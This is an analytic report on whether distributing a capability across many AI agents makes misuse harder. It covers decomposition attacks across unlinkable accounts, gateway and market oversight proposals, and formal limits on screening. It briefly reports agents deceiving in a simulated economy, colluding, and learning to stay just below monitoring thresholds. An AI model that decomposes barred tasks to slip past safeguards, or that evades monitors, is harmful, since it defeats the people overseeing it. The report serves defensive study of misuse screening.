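# Whether Splitting a Capability Across Many AI Agents Makes It Harder to Misuse

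## What it means to split a capability across many agents

Most work on AI safety focuses on a single powerful system that one company builds, tests and restricts. Some researchers expect general ability to appear first in groups of cooperating AI programs, each fairly narrow, and think such groups may be easier to govern than one system that can do everything. Splitting a capability this way could make misuse harder if a bad actor needed the whole group, because whoever controls access to it could then screen requests and refuse the dangerous ones. However, a determined person could request the parts separately, in forms that look harmless, and put them together themselves.

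The dispute matters most where a single successful misuse would be catastrophic. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. By July 2026, Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026) thought that a major AI-enabled biological attack might be possible within months or years. They also wrote, in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, that new models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Biologists and security engineers have legitimate uses for much the same abilities, and switching them off for everyone would hinder that work, so the problem is deciding who should have access.

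### Agents, orchestrators and networks

The Singapore Consensus defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards a goal, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings, with little or no human oversight. It might create files, use websites or delegate work to other agents. An orchestrator is an agent that specialises in delegation. It divides a task, hands out the pieces and combines the results. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for this arrangement, describes a main agent that passes sub-tasks to specialised sub-agents, several of which may run at the same time. Widely used coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor support it. Each sub-agent works in its own context and is responsible only for its own piece, so the record of its work may contain little about what the piece is for.

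*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, illustrates the idea with a financial report that a group of agents can produce but no single agent can. An orchestrator first asks a search agent for market news and company filings. A second agent, good at reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. A third, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. The orchestrator then writes a summary of the results.

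An agent network is a larger version of this, in which many agents with different skills, often under different owners, pass tasks and results to one another. *Internet of Agentic AI* (2026) models each node of the network as a platform, such as an institution, that hosts some agents. Each agent *a* has a set of capabilities *C(a)*, drawn from a list *T* of all the capabilities under consideration. The financial report needs searching, document reading, code execution and synthesis. No single *C(a)* contains all four, but the sets together do. Somebody also has to route the work in a sensible order and catch mistakes. Integrated performance is what the parts achieve when they work together on one goal, and it can differ a good deal from what each achieves alone.

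Tomašev and colleagues' "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that artificial general intelligence (a system able to do any task that humans routinely do) will first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. Their case is partly economic. A frontier model is expensive for most jobs, so cheaper specialists will find customers, and a router that picks the right specialist may be worth more than a better generalist. They also argue that single agents' abilities were uneven when they wrote. They put the time horizon of most models on software tasks at under three hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time.

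That second part already looks dated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) drew on evaluations of public models by the testing group METR, and concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. The economic argument still holds, since a cheap specialist can undercut a highly capable generalist at any level of ability. But it is much less relevant to misuse. It explains why businesses would use networks, but the generalist would still be available, and somebody planning an attack may not mind the price.

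A system can use many agents without splitting a capability among them. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 sub-agents for eight days and produced a prototype operating system. The sub-agents divided the labour, but one general model ran the project, and a single provider serves that model to anyone who signs up, so for the purposes of misuse it counts as a single system.

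### Three meanings of splitting

People use "splitting" for at least three different things, and arguments about one of them often get carried over to another.

A designer can split a capability on purpose by building narrow agents and placing them behind one gateway that every request has to pass through. The designer decides what each agent can do and can record everything that crosses the gateway. Tomašev and colleagues mention modular designs like this only briefly, because the developers would at least have the opportunity to build in safeguards.

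A market can produce the same division without anyone planning it, when independent operators offer agents with different skills and the agents find and hire one another. The Agent2Agent standard already supports this. An agent publishes a "card" that lists its capabilities and how to reach it, and other companies' agents can read the card and delegate work to it. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that over 150 organisations support the standard, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud services. A market has no gateway unless someone creates one, and the identity checks, activity records and access rules that Tomašev and colleagues propose would provide part of one. They also warn that people might not notice at once when such a network became generally capable, since a better orchestrator alone could make it so.

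Finally, a user can split a task through decomposition, which means dividing it into parts that they can request separately, often so that no single request reveals the purpose. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes misuse in which an attacker spreads one harmful task over many accounts and each conversation looks benign. The attacker in effect becomes a private orchestrator who knows the goal, collects the answers, and does the assembly, which means combining the separately obtained parts into the finished result.

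The designer's gateway and the market are structures that people propose or predict. Decomposition by a user is the threat to both. It is equally a threat to a single system, because a person can send three innocent-looking requests to one model.

### A task with three parts

Suppose a provider bars a task that requires three parts, A, B and C. Many users want each part for ordinary purposes. The provider can easily refuse a direct request for the whole task, but requests for the separate parts are harder to handle.

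Screening means deciding whether to serve a request, based on the request itself, the requester or the history. A provider can judge each request alone, judge it together with the rest of that account's history, or consider requests to many agents or from many accounts together, which is network-level screening. The table shows what information the provider would have at each of these three levels.

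| Who is asking | Each request alone | Each account's history | The whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with one account | One ordinary part at a time | A, B and C together | A, B and C from one account |
| One person with three accounts | One ordinary part at a time | One ordinary part per account | A, B and C from three accounts |
| Three strangers | One ordinary part at a time | One ordinary part per account | A, B and C from three accounts |

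Judging requests one by one never finds anything, however good the judge is, because each request is ordinary. Reviewing account histories catches the careless attacker. Only the network-level view brings together all the parts that a careful attacker collects, and even there the second and third rows look the same. They differ in whether one person or group gets all three answers, which happens outside the service.

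The example follows one in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes two worlds with identical requests, accounts and timing. In one world the people asking for A, B and C pool their answers, and in the other they have never met. The paper defines a "linkable group" as a set of requests that the service can associate with one another, and an "access coalition" as a party that receives a set of answers and can use them together. One coalition may control many groups, and one group may mix the requests of unrelated people. The paper then proves limits on what any screening rule can achieve using only the service's own records.

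Linkage is knowing that separate requests or accounts belong to the same actor. Providers can infer some of this from account details, timing and network routes, but only imperfectly. When they can't tell whether requests are linked, stopping one person using three accounts means also refusing some requests from unrelated people. Each legitimate request refused is a false block, and too many false blocks make a service useless to its legitimate users.

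### Comparing like with like

A screened network should be compared with a screened single system, because providers already screen their strongest single systems. Comparing a carefully screened network with a single system that serves everybody would easily make splitting look good. Splitting makes misuse harder if a misuser gets less from the screened network than from the screened single system when both wrongly block legitimate requests at similar rates.

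A provider can offer a general system to the public and hold back part of its ability without splitting the system into agents, as Anthropic already does. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with beneficial projects in those fields can apply for Mythos. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's classifiers block high-risk security work and most biology research tasks, and an older, weaker Claude model answers instead.

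The safeguards do block some harmless requests, but the rate of blocking has been falling. When the first model of this line came out in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. In early testing of the November version, the company recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks than with the previous version, and it says the protection is as robust as before. A network has to do better than these safeguards as they improve.

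In principle, splitting a capability across many agents could make misuse harder or easier. Someone who gets past a single system's safeguards may get the whole capability, while getting past one narrow agent's safeguards yields only one part. But someone who splits a task into three requests to a single system leaves all three in one company's records. If the requests go to three independent operators instead, each operator sees only one ordinary customer, unless the operators share what they know.

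### When splitting would help

Whether a split adds protection for a particular task depends on four conditions.

1. No part suffices alone. If one agent can finish the barred task unaided, the misuser needs only that agent. Rising model ability makes this harder to guarantee, because an agent with a narrow job may run on a model that is not narrow at all.

2. The parts are not available elsewhere. The most important outside source is the open-weight model, a model whose developer publishes its parameters, so that anyone can run it without a provider's screening. The Singapore Consensus puts such models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. A part that only a screened agent can supply today may therefore be a free download next year. Human specialists are another source.

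3. Assembly is hard. Sun and colleagues keep two kinds of success apart for this reason: the attacker may hold an answer to every part, or the answers may also fit together into something that passes a test of the complete task. Where fitting them together is easy the distinction hardly matters, and *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) contains a proof that two agents, each safely contained, can jointly reach a forbidden goal that neither reaches alone.

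4. The screener can tell who collects the parts. This is linkage again, and in a market it has to extend across operators who may be competitors.

How much availability and linkage matter depends on how hard assembly is. If assembly outside the network were hard enough, a person could hold all three parts and still have nothing usable, so it would matter little where the parts came from or who knew about it. If assembly is easy, availability and linkage both have to hold, because the screener can withhold the last part only if it knows who has the others, and withholding it helps only if nobody else supplies it. For work done entirely on a computer, easy assembly looks like the safer assumption, since orchestration software is now a standard feature of coding tools and an attacker can run it privately.

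## The case that a network of agents is easier to police

If a dangerous ability existed only while many agents worked together, whoever controls how they work together could deny it to a particular user. The pieces of this argument come from several writers, and none of them sets it out in full as an argument about misuse. Put in order, it has four premises:

1. Agents pass work to one another at points where somebody can watch and stop them.
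2. Whoever watches those points can recognise misuse and will refuse it.
3. Nobody can copy enough of the network to run the dangerous ability in private.
4. No single agent, inside the network or outside it, can do the barred task alone.

If all four premises hold, anyone who wants the prohibited task done has to go through the network, and its operators can refuse. But the provider of a single screened system can also refuse, and the writers who defend the premises say little about which would be better at refusing.

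### General ability as a set of services

Much of this thinking goes back to *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler described general ability as a large set of services that each do a bounded task, with some coordinating others. He objected to the picture of advanced AI as one mind with goals of its own. A self-driving car that can talk to its passengers, for instance, would combine separate components for vision, planning and speech recognition. One of the services is developing new services, so the set can grow to cover whatever people want done.

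Dividing AI into separate services helps if the worry is that an AI will pursue aims of its own. Drexler's example is a translation system, which takes in text and gives back text. It could contain a great deal of knowledge about chemistry and engineering without its task requiring it to plan anything. A malicious user is a different problem, because the user supplies the aim and can cause harm even when every service works as its designers intended.

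Drexler wrote that AI services are neutral in their possible uses, that people can already do deliberate harm with them, and that more advanced services could help them do more. He also expected such services to help with detection and defence, and he recommended work on spotting potential bad actors. His brief discussion doesn't claim that dividing ability into services would keep it from such people. A service that develops new services arguably makes that harder, since a user could order a component that nobody offers. Any screening would have to cover the making of agents as well as their use.

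In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler proposes organising AI as an "agency". Competing models propose plans, humans choose among them with advice from other AI systems, specialised agents carry out the steps, and separate systems monitor budgets, milestones and compliance. He argues that even guaranteed good behaviour by the AI wouldn't be enough for safety, because the people who deploy it might be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious. He concludes that "stable AI safety requires stable defense." The monitoring systems in his agency report to the humans in charge, so an attacker who was in charge would receive those reports.

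The essay also lists conditions that make it hard for AI systems to conspire against people: there are many systems with different histories and conflicting objectives, communication between them is restricted, and a plot fails if any one member defects. Most of these conditions don't hinder a malicious user, because the agents don't need to conspire. Each can answer an ordinary request honestly while only the user knows what the answers are for.

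The point about defection partly carries over. If a task needs five agents and one of them refuses, the task stops. But Drexler also recommends having several competing systems for the same job, because competition improves the answers, and a user refused by one supplier can then ask another. If three suppliers each independently refuse a bad request 90 per cent of the time, all three will refuse it only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). A network gets the benefit of many possible refusals only if suppliers of the same part share what they know about their customers.

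### Owners, roles and gateways

Tomašev and colleagues, who cite Drexler's report as a precedent, describe infrastructure that could support this kind of sharing. They want agents to trade in a controlled market with four layers of protection: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. They don't expect any single measure to be enough, and they rely on the layers failing for different reasons.

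Under the market rules, every agent would have an unforgeable cryptographic identifier in a central directory, and its owner would have to prove their legal identity before the agent could enter. An agent created by another agent would be linked to the same owner. Before taking on high-stakes work, an agent might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if an overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

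This is probably the plan's most useful measure against misuse, because it gives separate operators a common way to see that two requests come from the same owner. Operators can't use it to tell whether two properly registered owners are working together, as Sun and colleagues' example of partners and strangers with identical records shows. The measure also has little to do with splitting, since companies that each serve a general model could get much the same benefit by sharing a register of customers.

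Each agent would also register a role, such as data analyst or code executor, and the market would tie its permissions to that role. This follows the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the access its job requires. Someone who took over the data analyst could read the tables an analyst needs, but couldn't run code. But the roles don't restrict customers, so a misuser can hire several agents that all stay within their roles. Tomašev and colleagues partly address this by saying that only requests from certified agents should lead to high-stakes actions. In practice, preventing misuse would then depend on whoever checks the customers and issues the certificates.

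Gateways address the combining of abilities more directly. The market would contain nested sub-markets with barriers between them, so an agent that executes code could call an agent that holds data only through a monitored gateway that deliberately slows their exchanges. Suppose parts A, B and C of the barred task each belong to a different sub-market. If the agent that does A hands its result to the agent that does B, the gateway's operator sees both parts and the connection between them. If the user collects each result personally, no traffic between agents reveals the connection. Tomašev and colleagues also propose that humans verify outputs before they affect the outside world, but this helps only if the person checking can tell what an ordinary-looking result is for.

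The plan also includes capability caps, which would take effect when monitoring showed that some agents were using an outsized share of computing power, creating new agents unusually fast or suddenly succeeding at many more benchmark tasks. The operators could then quarantine the agents or ration their resources, and in an emergency they could disable whole classes of risky tools. Other monitoring would map which agents work together, to find stable, tightly linked groups that behave like a persistent "intelligence core". Existing methods for finding such groups come from the study of human social networks. Tomašev and colleagues admit that these methods would need extending, because operators can delete, copy and restart agents, and agents can create proxies.

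Caps and group detection suit a network that is becoming more capable as a whole, which is what Tomašev and colleagues mainly worry about. But a person who wants one barred task done might use a few agents for an afternoon, while a firm that has automated its accounts would have the kind of stable, busy group that the monitoring is designed to detect. Thresholds low enough to catch that person would also produce many false blocks at such firms.

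### Whether a network is more governable

Tomašev and colleagues argue more broadly from these measures that a multi-agent system "may potentially prove to be a more governable substrate" than a single AGI. They reason that people would regulate a transparent system of interactions between models instead of aligning an opaque process inside one model. People could then assign responsibility to particular agents and slow down particular exchanges.

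The paper argues that a network is easier to police, but it has no experiment, simulation or measured comparison with a single system to test this. It concludes that many of the measures still need to be developed in practice. The transparency is part of the proposed design, and agent markets don't have it automatically. The paper also warns that responsibility is hard to trace across many agents and that centralised oversight may not be possible. It adds that standard evaluations could identify AGI in a single system, whereas a network might have no clear moment at which it became generally capable. That would make the network harder to police, because an operator unaware of its capabilities wouldn't know what to screen for.

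The comparison suits an AI with bad goals better than a user with bad goals. To stop a misuser, a provider mostly needs to know what people ask for and what they receive, and both already pass through its servers when it runs a single system. It doesn't have to understand the model's internal reasoning. A network adds a record of the hand-overs between agents. That record would be valuable if it revealed a purpose that wasn't clear from the requests, but the provider of a single system can also log the tools its model uses and the work it delegates. So the network's advantage looks small, though it has yet to be measured.

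### What can go wrong at the gates

Even if the infrastructure works as intended, somebody has to run it. The framework that Tomašev and colleagues propose needs some central enforcement, and they warn that if powerful people or the network itself captured the centre, the captors could disable the safeguards, bypass them or use them as a weapon. A single provider could be captured too, so this objection doesn't by itself favour a single system. But a network with one central gate loses the main advantage people expect from spreading a capability across many agents. A network with many independent gates would be harder to capture, though its operators would need to share information about customers, which is the coordination that the central gate was meant to provide.

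Human checks could also fail because there is too much to review. Tomašev and colleagues want people to verify consequential outputs, but they concede that a capable system might manipulate the reviewers or produce more interactions than they could review. Even a modest network could do the latter. If 1,000 agents each handed over work 100 times a day, and a reviewer needed one minute for each hand-over, reviewing a day's traffic would take about 1,670 hours, or more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. The reviewers would have to check only a sample or leave most of the reading to other AI systems. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that weaker AI systems might supervise stronger ones, and say that this needs more research as the stronger systems approach AGI. They also want to keep the conditions that trigger an intervention secret and changeable, because agents would probably learn to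 stay just below any fixed threshold.

Safety checks also use computing power and take time, so an agent that runs them may lose customers to one that doesn't. Economists call this adverse selection: when buyers can't easily judge quality, cheap and poor products drive out good ones. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, though they accept that the costs and risks of complex tasks can't always be estimated in advance. A certificate might attract a bank that wants a reliable agent, but not a misuser, who would prefer an agent without checks even at the same price. Certificates would affect misuse only if the market excluded uncertified agents and those agents had nowhere else to sell their services.

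*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes instead to build the checks into the infrastructure, so that no participant can save money by skipping them. The working paper comes from a foundation that promotes its own platform and token for this purpose, and it illustrates the idea with a design-level case study of cross-border payments. If the platform worked as described, it would even out costs among the agents that use it, but agents elsewhere would still be cheaper.

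A network can also be unsafe even when every agent in it passes inspection. Drexler warned in 2019 that connected services might develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. Ruan makes a similar point about collusion, which can develop among individually well-behaved agents in ways that audits of single agents miss. He cites a simulated economy in which 31.4 per cent of agents became deceptive during crises, although nothing explicitly rewarded deception. Both warnings concern what agents do without being told to. The proof in *Safety is Non-Compositional* also applies to misuse, because it concerns what two agents can reach together, regardless of who wants the result.

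Tomašev and colleagues call for adversarial tests of whole groups of agents, but the number of possible groups grows quickly as agents are added. A market with 100 agents has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, and each new or updated agent creates more combinations to test. A single system is simpler to test in one respect, because the tester can give it the whole prohibited task and see how far it gets.

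### A controller that nobody can copy

Gates can't stop someone who has a private copy of what they protect. Goertzel's 2026 essay *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* proposes a way to prevent this in a decentralised network, one that runs on many machines with no central owner. He is building such a network with colleagues at the SingularityNET project, and he worries that someone could copy a piece of it and replace its beneficial goals with their own.

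His solution centres on what he calls inference control, the part of a reasoning system that chooses the next step from the very many available. He considers this the hardest part of making logic-based AI work at scale. The system has to learn which steps to choose by recording which earlier ones were useful, and he expects lessons from many fields together to be much more useful than lessons from one. He would therefore use cryptography to protect this component and let most of the other reasoning run normally, because cryptography is slow and takes a lot of computing power.

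The protection uses two established techniques. The first, secret sharing, divides a piece of information among several holders so that a large enough group can reconstruct it but a smaller group can't learn anything about it. In a simple version, the secret is the number 42 and three machines hold the shares 17, 80 and 45. The shares add up to 142, and dropping the hundreds leaves 42. Any two shares give no information about the secret, because the third could make the result any number from 0 to 99.

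Multiparty computation lets the machines holding the shares calculate with secrets that none of them can see. Suppose a second secret, 30, exists as the shares 55, 60 and 15. Each machine adds its own two shares and again drops any hundreds, which gives 72, 40 and 60. These add up to 172, and dropping the hundreds leaves 72, the sum of 42 and 30. Goertzel would have the nodes of his network compute each control decision in this general way and reveal only the next step. There would be no file to steal, because the complete controller would never exist in readable form on any machine.

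He states the aim as a condition on the whole network, *W*. Let *Cap(W)* be what the network can do on a set of dangerous tasks, and let *Fork(W)* be the most that anyone could do on those tasks with whatever they managed to extract from it, given a certain budget and amount of time. Let *θ* be the level of ability at which a detached system could contribute to a catastrophe. The condition is then

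*Fork(W)* < *θ* < *Cap(W)*.

The condition is that the whole network lies above the danger threshold and every part that a thief could extract lies below it. A large gap between the whole and the parts isn't enough. If the threshold is 60 on some scale and a thief can extract a part that scores 70, the network fails the condition even if the whole scores 1,000.

Goertzel also wants a piece of reasoning to fail when enough of the participating nodes are missing, because a single node might do all the important work even when many take part. He would therefore choose the group that must authorise each step according to the knowledge the step requires. A question that draws on biology, chemistry and security might need approval from a minimum number of reputable nodes in each field, as well as from independent validators and a governance group.

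This idea is relevant to misuse because it would turn the authorising group into a kind of screener. But Goertzel writes that "non-forkability is not non-abusability". The cryptography does not stop a properly authorised group from giving a harmful answer to a bad question. He says the network would still need to screen tasks, limit how often people can ask, monitor use and be able to refuse requests.

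He lists other weaknesses. Someone could watch the network's outputs for long enough to train an imitation, or create enough fake identities to form an authorising group. A single carelessly kept log file could expose the controller. A new network would have little protection because it wouldn't yet have accumulated the experience that makes the whole more valuable than its parts.

Goertzel raises a more basic difficulty in the companion essay, *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, where he asks what would happen if a system a tenth as generally intelligent as his network could design a catastrophic bioweapon. An attacker may need an advantage in only one narrow field, while defenders have to be good at detecting and containing attacks in all of them. In his condition, *θ* might be very low for the tasks that matter most, and a stolen part of the network might exceed it. He also accepts that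 a state could rebuild enough of the network's advantage for itself, and that the problem of preventing capture of the network's governance is unsolved.

Even if the scheme worked perfectly, it would protect only against theft. Theft is a real risk for single systems, because someone could steal the parameters and run them without screening. But hiding the controller doesn't stop people from misusing a screened service by sending it requests. The protection also comes from the cryptography rather than from the agents being narrow, so a company could in principle use it on a component of a single model, if it could accept the overhead.

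### What single models can already do

All of this matters much less if one agent can do the barred task alone. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no individual model had come close to general ability, and the short time horizons of models at that time, meaning the length of task they could complete, supported the claim. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original plot showed frontier models' time horizons doubling every four months, which would be an eightfold increase in a year. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues adds tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and it finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

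In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert would take to do each task, then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts each AI agent's chance of success from that time. A model with a ten-hour horizon would fail about half the tasks that take an expert ten hours, but it would still complete some much longer ones.

The same evaluation found gaps in the models' abilities. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that work inside companies is messier than benchmark tasks. He cites data from OpenAI and Google that show far shorter horizons on real work, and says that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew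 much more slowly between June and October than forecasters' extrapolations implied. A model's horizon at 80 per cent is always shorter than its horizon at 50 per cent, so the two levels aren't directly comparable, but the slower growth is a fair objection to simply extrapolating the trend.

The premise that no single agent has the capability may hold for general ability, but the argument about misuse needs it to hold for the particular task that a provider wants to bar. A model that can't yet design a useful evaluation arguably lacks full general ability, so a network could still be the first to reach it, as the patchwork AGI hypothesis predicts. But a model can lack some abilities, such as judging philosophy well, and still be able to do the barred task on its own.

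The premise that a harmful task needs a network of agents looks weak for software. Developers can check automatically whether a program works, and this kind of checking has let them train models very effectively on coding and mathematics. One strong model may therefore be enough for a harmful software task. The premise is more plausible where success is hard to define or slow to confirm because, as Newsroom America notes, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) is harder to apply there. Laboratory biology probably belongs in this group, since an experiment can take weeks and needs equipment and people. Even so, one model might do all of the computer work involved.

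A defender of networks could reply that the agents need only narrow permissions, and that a very capable model can be safe in a narrow role. Drexler's translation system, for example, may know a lot of chemistry and still only translate. This is a reasonable way to design a product, but the protection now comes from restricting access to a general model rather than from splitting up the capability. The provider of a single system can restrict access too. The protection also lasts only while the misuser can't reach the same model, or one as good, through a service that grants it wider permissions.

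## What can be proved about screening separate requests

Restricting access to a single model or a network of agents depends on screening, and researchers have proved several limits on how well any screener can do. The proofs concern a single service, but they require so few assumptions about it that they are also relevant to networks.

### Permitted parts and barred results

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, treat a safeguard as a function that passes any text in a permitted set and replaces any other text with something harmless, such as a refusal. They first show that judging the meaning of even one text is hard. If the text is a computer program, for example, Rice's theorem rules out any general method of telling from the code how the program will behave. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory.

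Later work found similar obstacles under other assumptions. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) constructs language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from benign ones. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can predict in general whether an agent will run a dangerous program. If memory and running time are limited, prediction is possible in principle but can take impractically long.

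The more important argument in *LLM Censorship* for decomposition would hold even if the screener judged every text perfectly. Glukhov and colleagues write a barred result *w* as *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ), where the *e*'s are parts and *S* is the structure that fits them together. Any complex text can be broken into simpler pieces, down to single letters, which a service has to permit or it couldn't produce text at all. So every barred text can be divided into permitted parts, which a user can request in separate conversations.

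In the example of the letters, though, someone who knows which letters to put in which order already has the text, and learns nothing from receiving an alphabet. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the user has to know *S* and what to ask for, and that the practical risk needs assessing case by case. They have proved that judging outputs separately can't guarantee safety, but not that any particular person could assemble the outputs.

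They also left out "global" safeguards, which consider several inputs and outputs together, though they expected these to remain vulnerable. They recommended treating misuse as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users, instead of relying on better classifiers.

### Safety as a limit on leaked information

A year later, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, stopped asking whether each answer is permitted and measured how much the user learns. Suppose a barred question has one correct answer, and the user's confidence in it is *p* before using the service and *q* afterwards. The leakage is then

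*q* × log(*q*/*p*).

The logarithm measures the proportional rise in confidence, and multiplying by *q* gives more weight to a user who ends up nearly certain. Rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the first counts as a leak of about 1.98 units and the second as about 0.02.

A service counts as safe if the expected leakage stays below a chosen limit, whatever the user asks. If a safeguard keeps the leakage from each answer below *ε* but can't take earlier conversations into account, *k* answers can leak up to *kε*, plus more if the answers depend on one another. To keep the total below a fixed limit, the provider has to set the limit for each answer by dividing the total limit by the number of questions a user might ask.

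Glukhov and colleagues illustrate the loss of usefulness to legitimate users with a deliberately simple safeguard that returns the model's answer with probability *t* and an empty reply otherwise. Suppose the most revealing answer would leak 1 unit and the provider will tolerate 0.5 units in total. If each user can ask only one question, *t* can be 0.5. With 100 questions per user, each question may leak only 0.005 units on average, so *t* falls to 0.005 and a legitimate user gets an answer to one question in 200 on average.

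A better safeguard would waste less, but the paper also proves a limit on every safeguard that meets the leakage condition. Roughly, a user can benefit a lot only if what they want to know is sufficiently different from the barred knowledge. These safeguards therefore mainly hinder people such as vaccine researchers, whose ordinary questions resemble the barred ones. In the paper's experiment with multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, a weaker model generally got more information from a stronger, filtered model by combining permitted answers than by using a standard method of defeating its safeguards.

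Glukhov and colleagues compare this with the history of data privacy. Data holders used to remove names from datasets to protect people, but researchers identified individuals from combinations of the remaining details. Differential privacy, a later approach, limits how much a release of data can reveal about any one person. A provider could similarly give each user a leakage budget, but it would need to know how many questions each person had asked across all their accounts, because someone with ten unlinked accounts would get ten budgets.

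### Two worlds with the same records

Sun and colleagues study this case, in which an attacker can use accounts that the service can't link. They prove that a screener can't tell the world of partners from the world of strangers. They assume that the requests, accounts, times and any random choices the screener makes are the same in both worlds. The screener sees the same first request in both, so it makes the same decision. It then sees the same second request with the same history, so it again makes the same decision, and so on. If it serves all three requests, someone holds the complete set in the world of partners, but nobody does in the world of strangers.

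Anything the service computes from the requests comes out the same in both worlds, so using a better model to read them doesn't help. Sun and colleagues prove that this covers draft answers, risk scores, summaries and even further training on the traffic. Such analysis can establish what a request provides, but to learn where the answer goes, the service needs evidence from outside the requests, such as a verified identity or a record of how someone used the output.

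A very cautious provider could try to be safe in every scenario consistent with its records. Suppose 11 people ask for A, 21 for B and 31 for C, and one person in each group may be the attacker. If the provider serves even one request of each kind, the attacker might get all three parts. The provider therefore has to refuse every request for at least one part. Choosing A refuses the fewest people, but ten of the 11 refusals are false blocks.

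### What a budget of false blocks buys

Most providers would accept some risk in return for fewer refusals. Sun and colleagues work out the best possible tradeoff between the two for an idealized screener that remembers all requests, has unlimited computing power and knows exactly what each request provides. They begin with an attacker who asks once for each part and doesn't retry. Their central assumption, "role exchangeability", is that all requests for the same part are equally likely to be the attacker's, given everything the screener can see.

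For each barred task, take the part that the fewest legitimate users want, and count their requests for it. *D* is the sum of these counts over all barred tasks. *B* is the number of false blocks that the provider will accept on average (a budget, unrelated to part B). The lowest attack success rate that any screener can achieve is then

attack success rate = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

If 10 legitimate users want A, 20 want B and 30 want C, *D* is 10. With a limit of 2 false blocks, the provider can reduce the attacker's success rate to 1 − 2/10, or 80 per cent, by refusing each request for A with probability 20 per cent and allowing all other requests. Refusing requests for B instead, under the same limit, would stop the attacker only 10 per cent of the time, because twice as many legitimate users want B.

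The proof uses the same reasoning. The attacker's request for A looks like the ten others, so a rule that refuses it with probability *r* also refuses the others with probability *r* on average. This results in an expected 10*r* false blocks for A, 20*r* for B and 30*r* for C.

When there are several barred tasks, the provider should make one random decision for all of them. With two tasks like this one, *D* is 20, and a budget of 4 lets the provider disrupt each task 20 per cent of the time. An attacker who needs only one of the two tasks then fails 20 per cent of the time if a single decision covers both, but only 4 per cent of the time if the provider decides separately for each.

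The size of the service makes no difference if the cap is a percentage. In the example, stopping the task completely means refusing 10 of 60 legitimate requests, or about 17 per cent. With a cap of 1 per cent, the attacker still succeeds 94 per cent of the time. These figures would be the same with ten times as many users of every kind.

But the bound is severe only when every part is in common use. If only one legitimate user wanted A, *D* would be 1 and a budget of 2 would stop the attack. The provider would also do much better if it could recognise its legitimate customers. For example, if everyone who wanted A for an ordinary purpose had a long-standing account and the attacker had a new one, role exchangeability would no longer hold, and the provider could refuse A only to newcomers.

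Sun and colleagues used their own data to calculate the false-block rate needed to stop every attack in two extreme cases. The rate was about 0.80 per cent when legitimate users were recognisable and 17.54 per cent when every legitimate user was also unfamiliar. They then generated hundreds of random arrangements between these extremes. With false blocks at 1 per cent, attacks against a rule that refused unfamiliar users had a median success rate of about 80 per cent, and the rate was between 36 and 91 per cent in nine-tenths of the arrangements.

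### When people try again

The favourable case gets worse if people whom the service refuses can ask again. Let *R* be the number of attempts that each person makes before giving up, and let *β* be the share of all legitimate requests, including repeats, that the provider refuses. Let *d* be the share of legitimate users whom it would have to turn away to stop every attack. The lowest possible attack success rate becomes

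max(0, 1 − *β*/(*d*(*R* − (*R* − 1)*β*))).

If *d* = 0.008 and the cap is *β* = 1 per cent, the provider has to turn away 8 of every 1,000 legitimate users. If nobody retries, that is 8 refusals in 1,000 requests, which is within the cap, and the success rate is 0. If each person makes up to two attempts, the provider has to refuse the same 8 people twice, which makes 16 refusals in 1,008 requests, or about 1.6 per cent. It can do this only about 63 per cent of the time without exceeding the cap, so the success rate is about 37 per cent. With up to sixteen attempts, the provider would have to make 128 refusals in 1,120 requests, or about 11 per cent, and the success rate rises to about 92 per cent.

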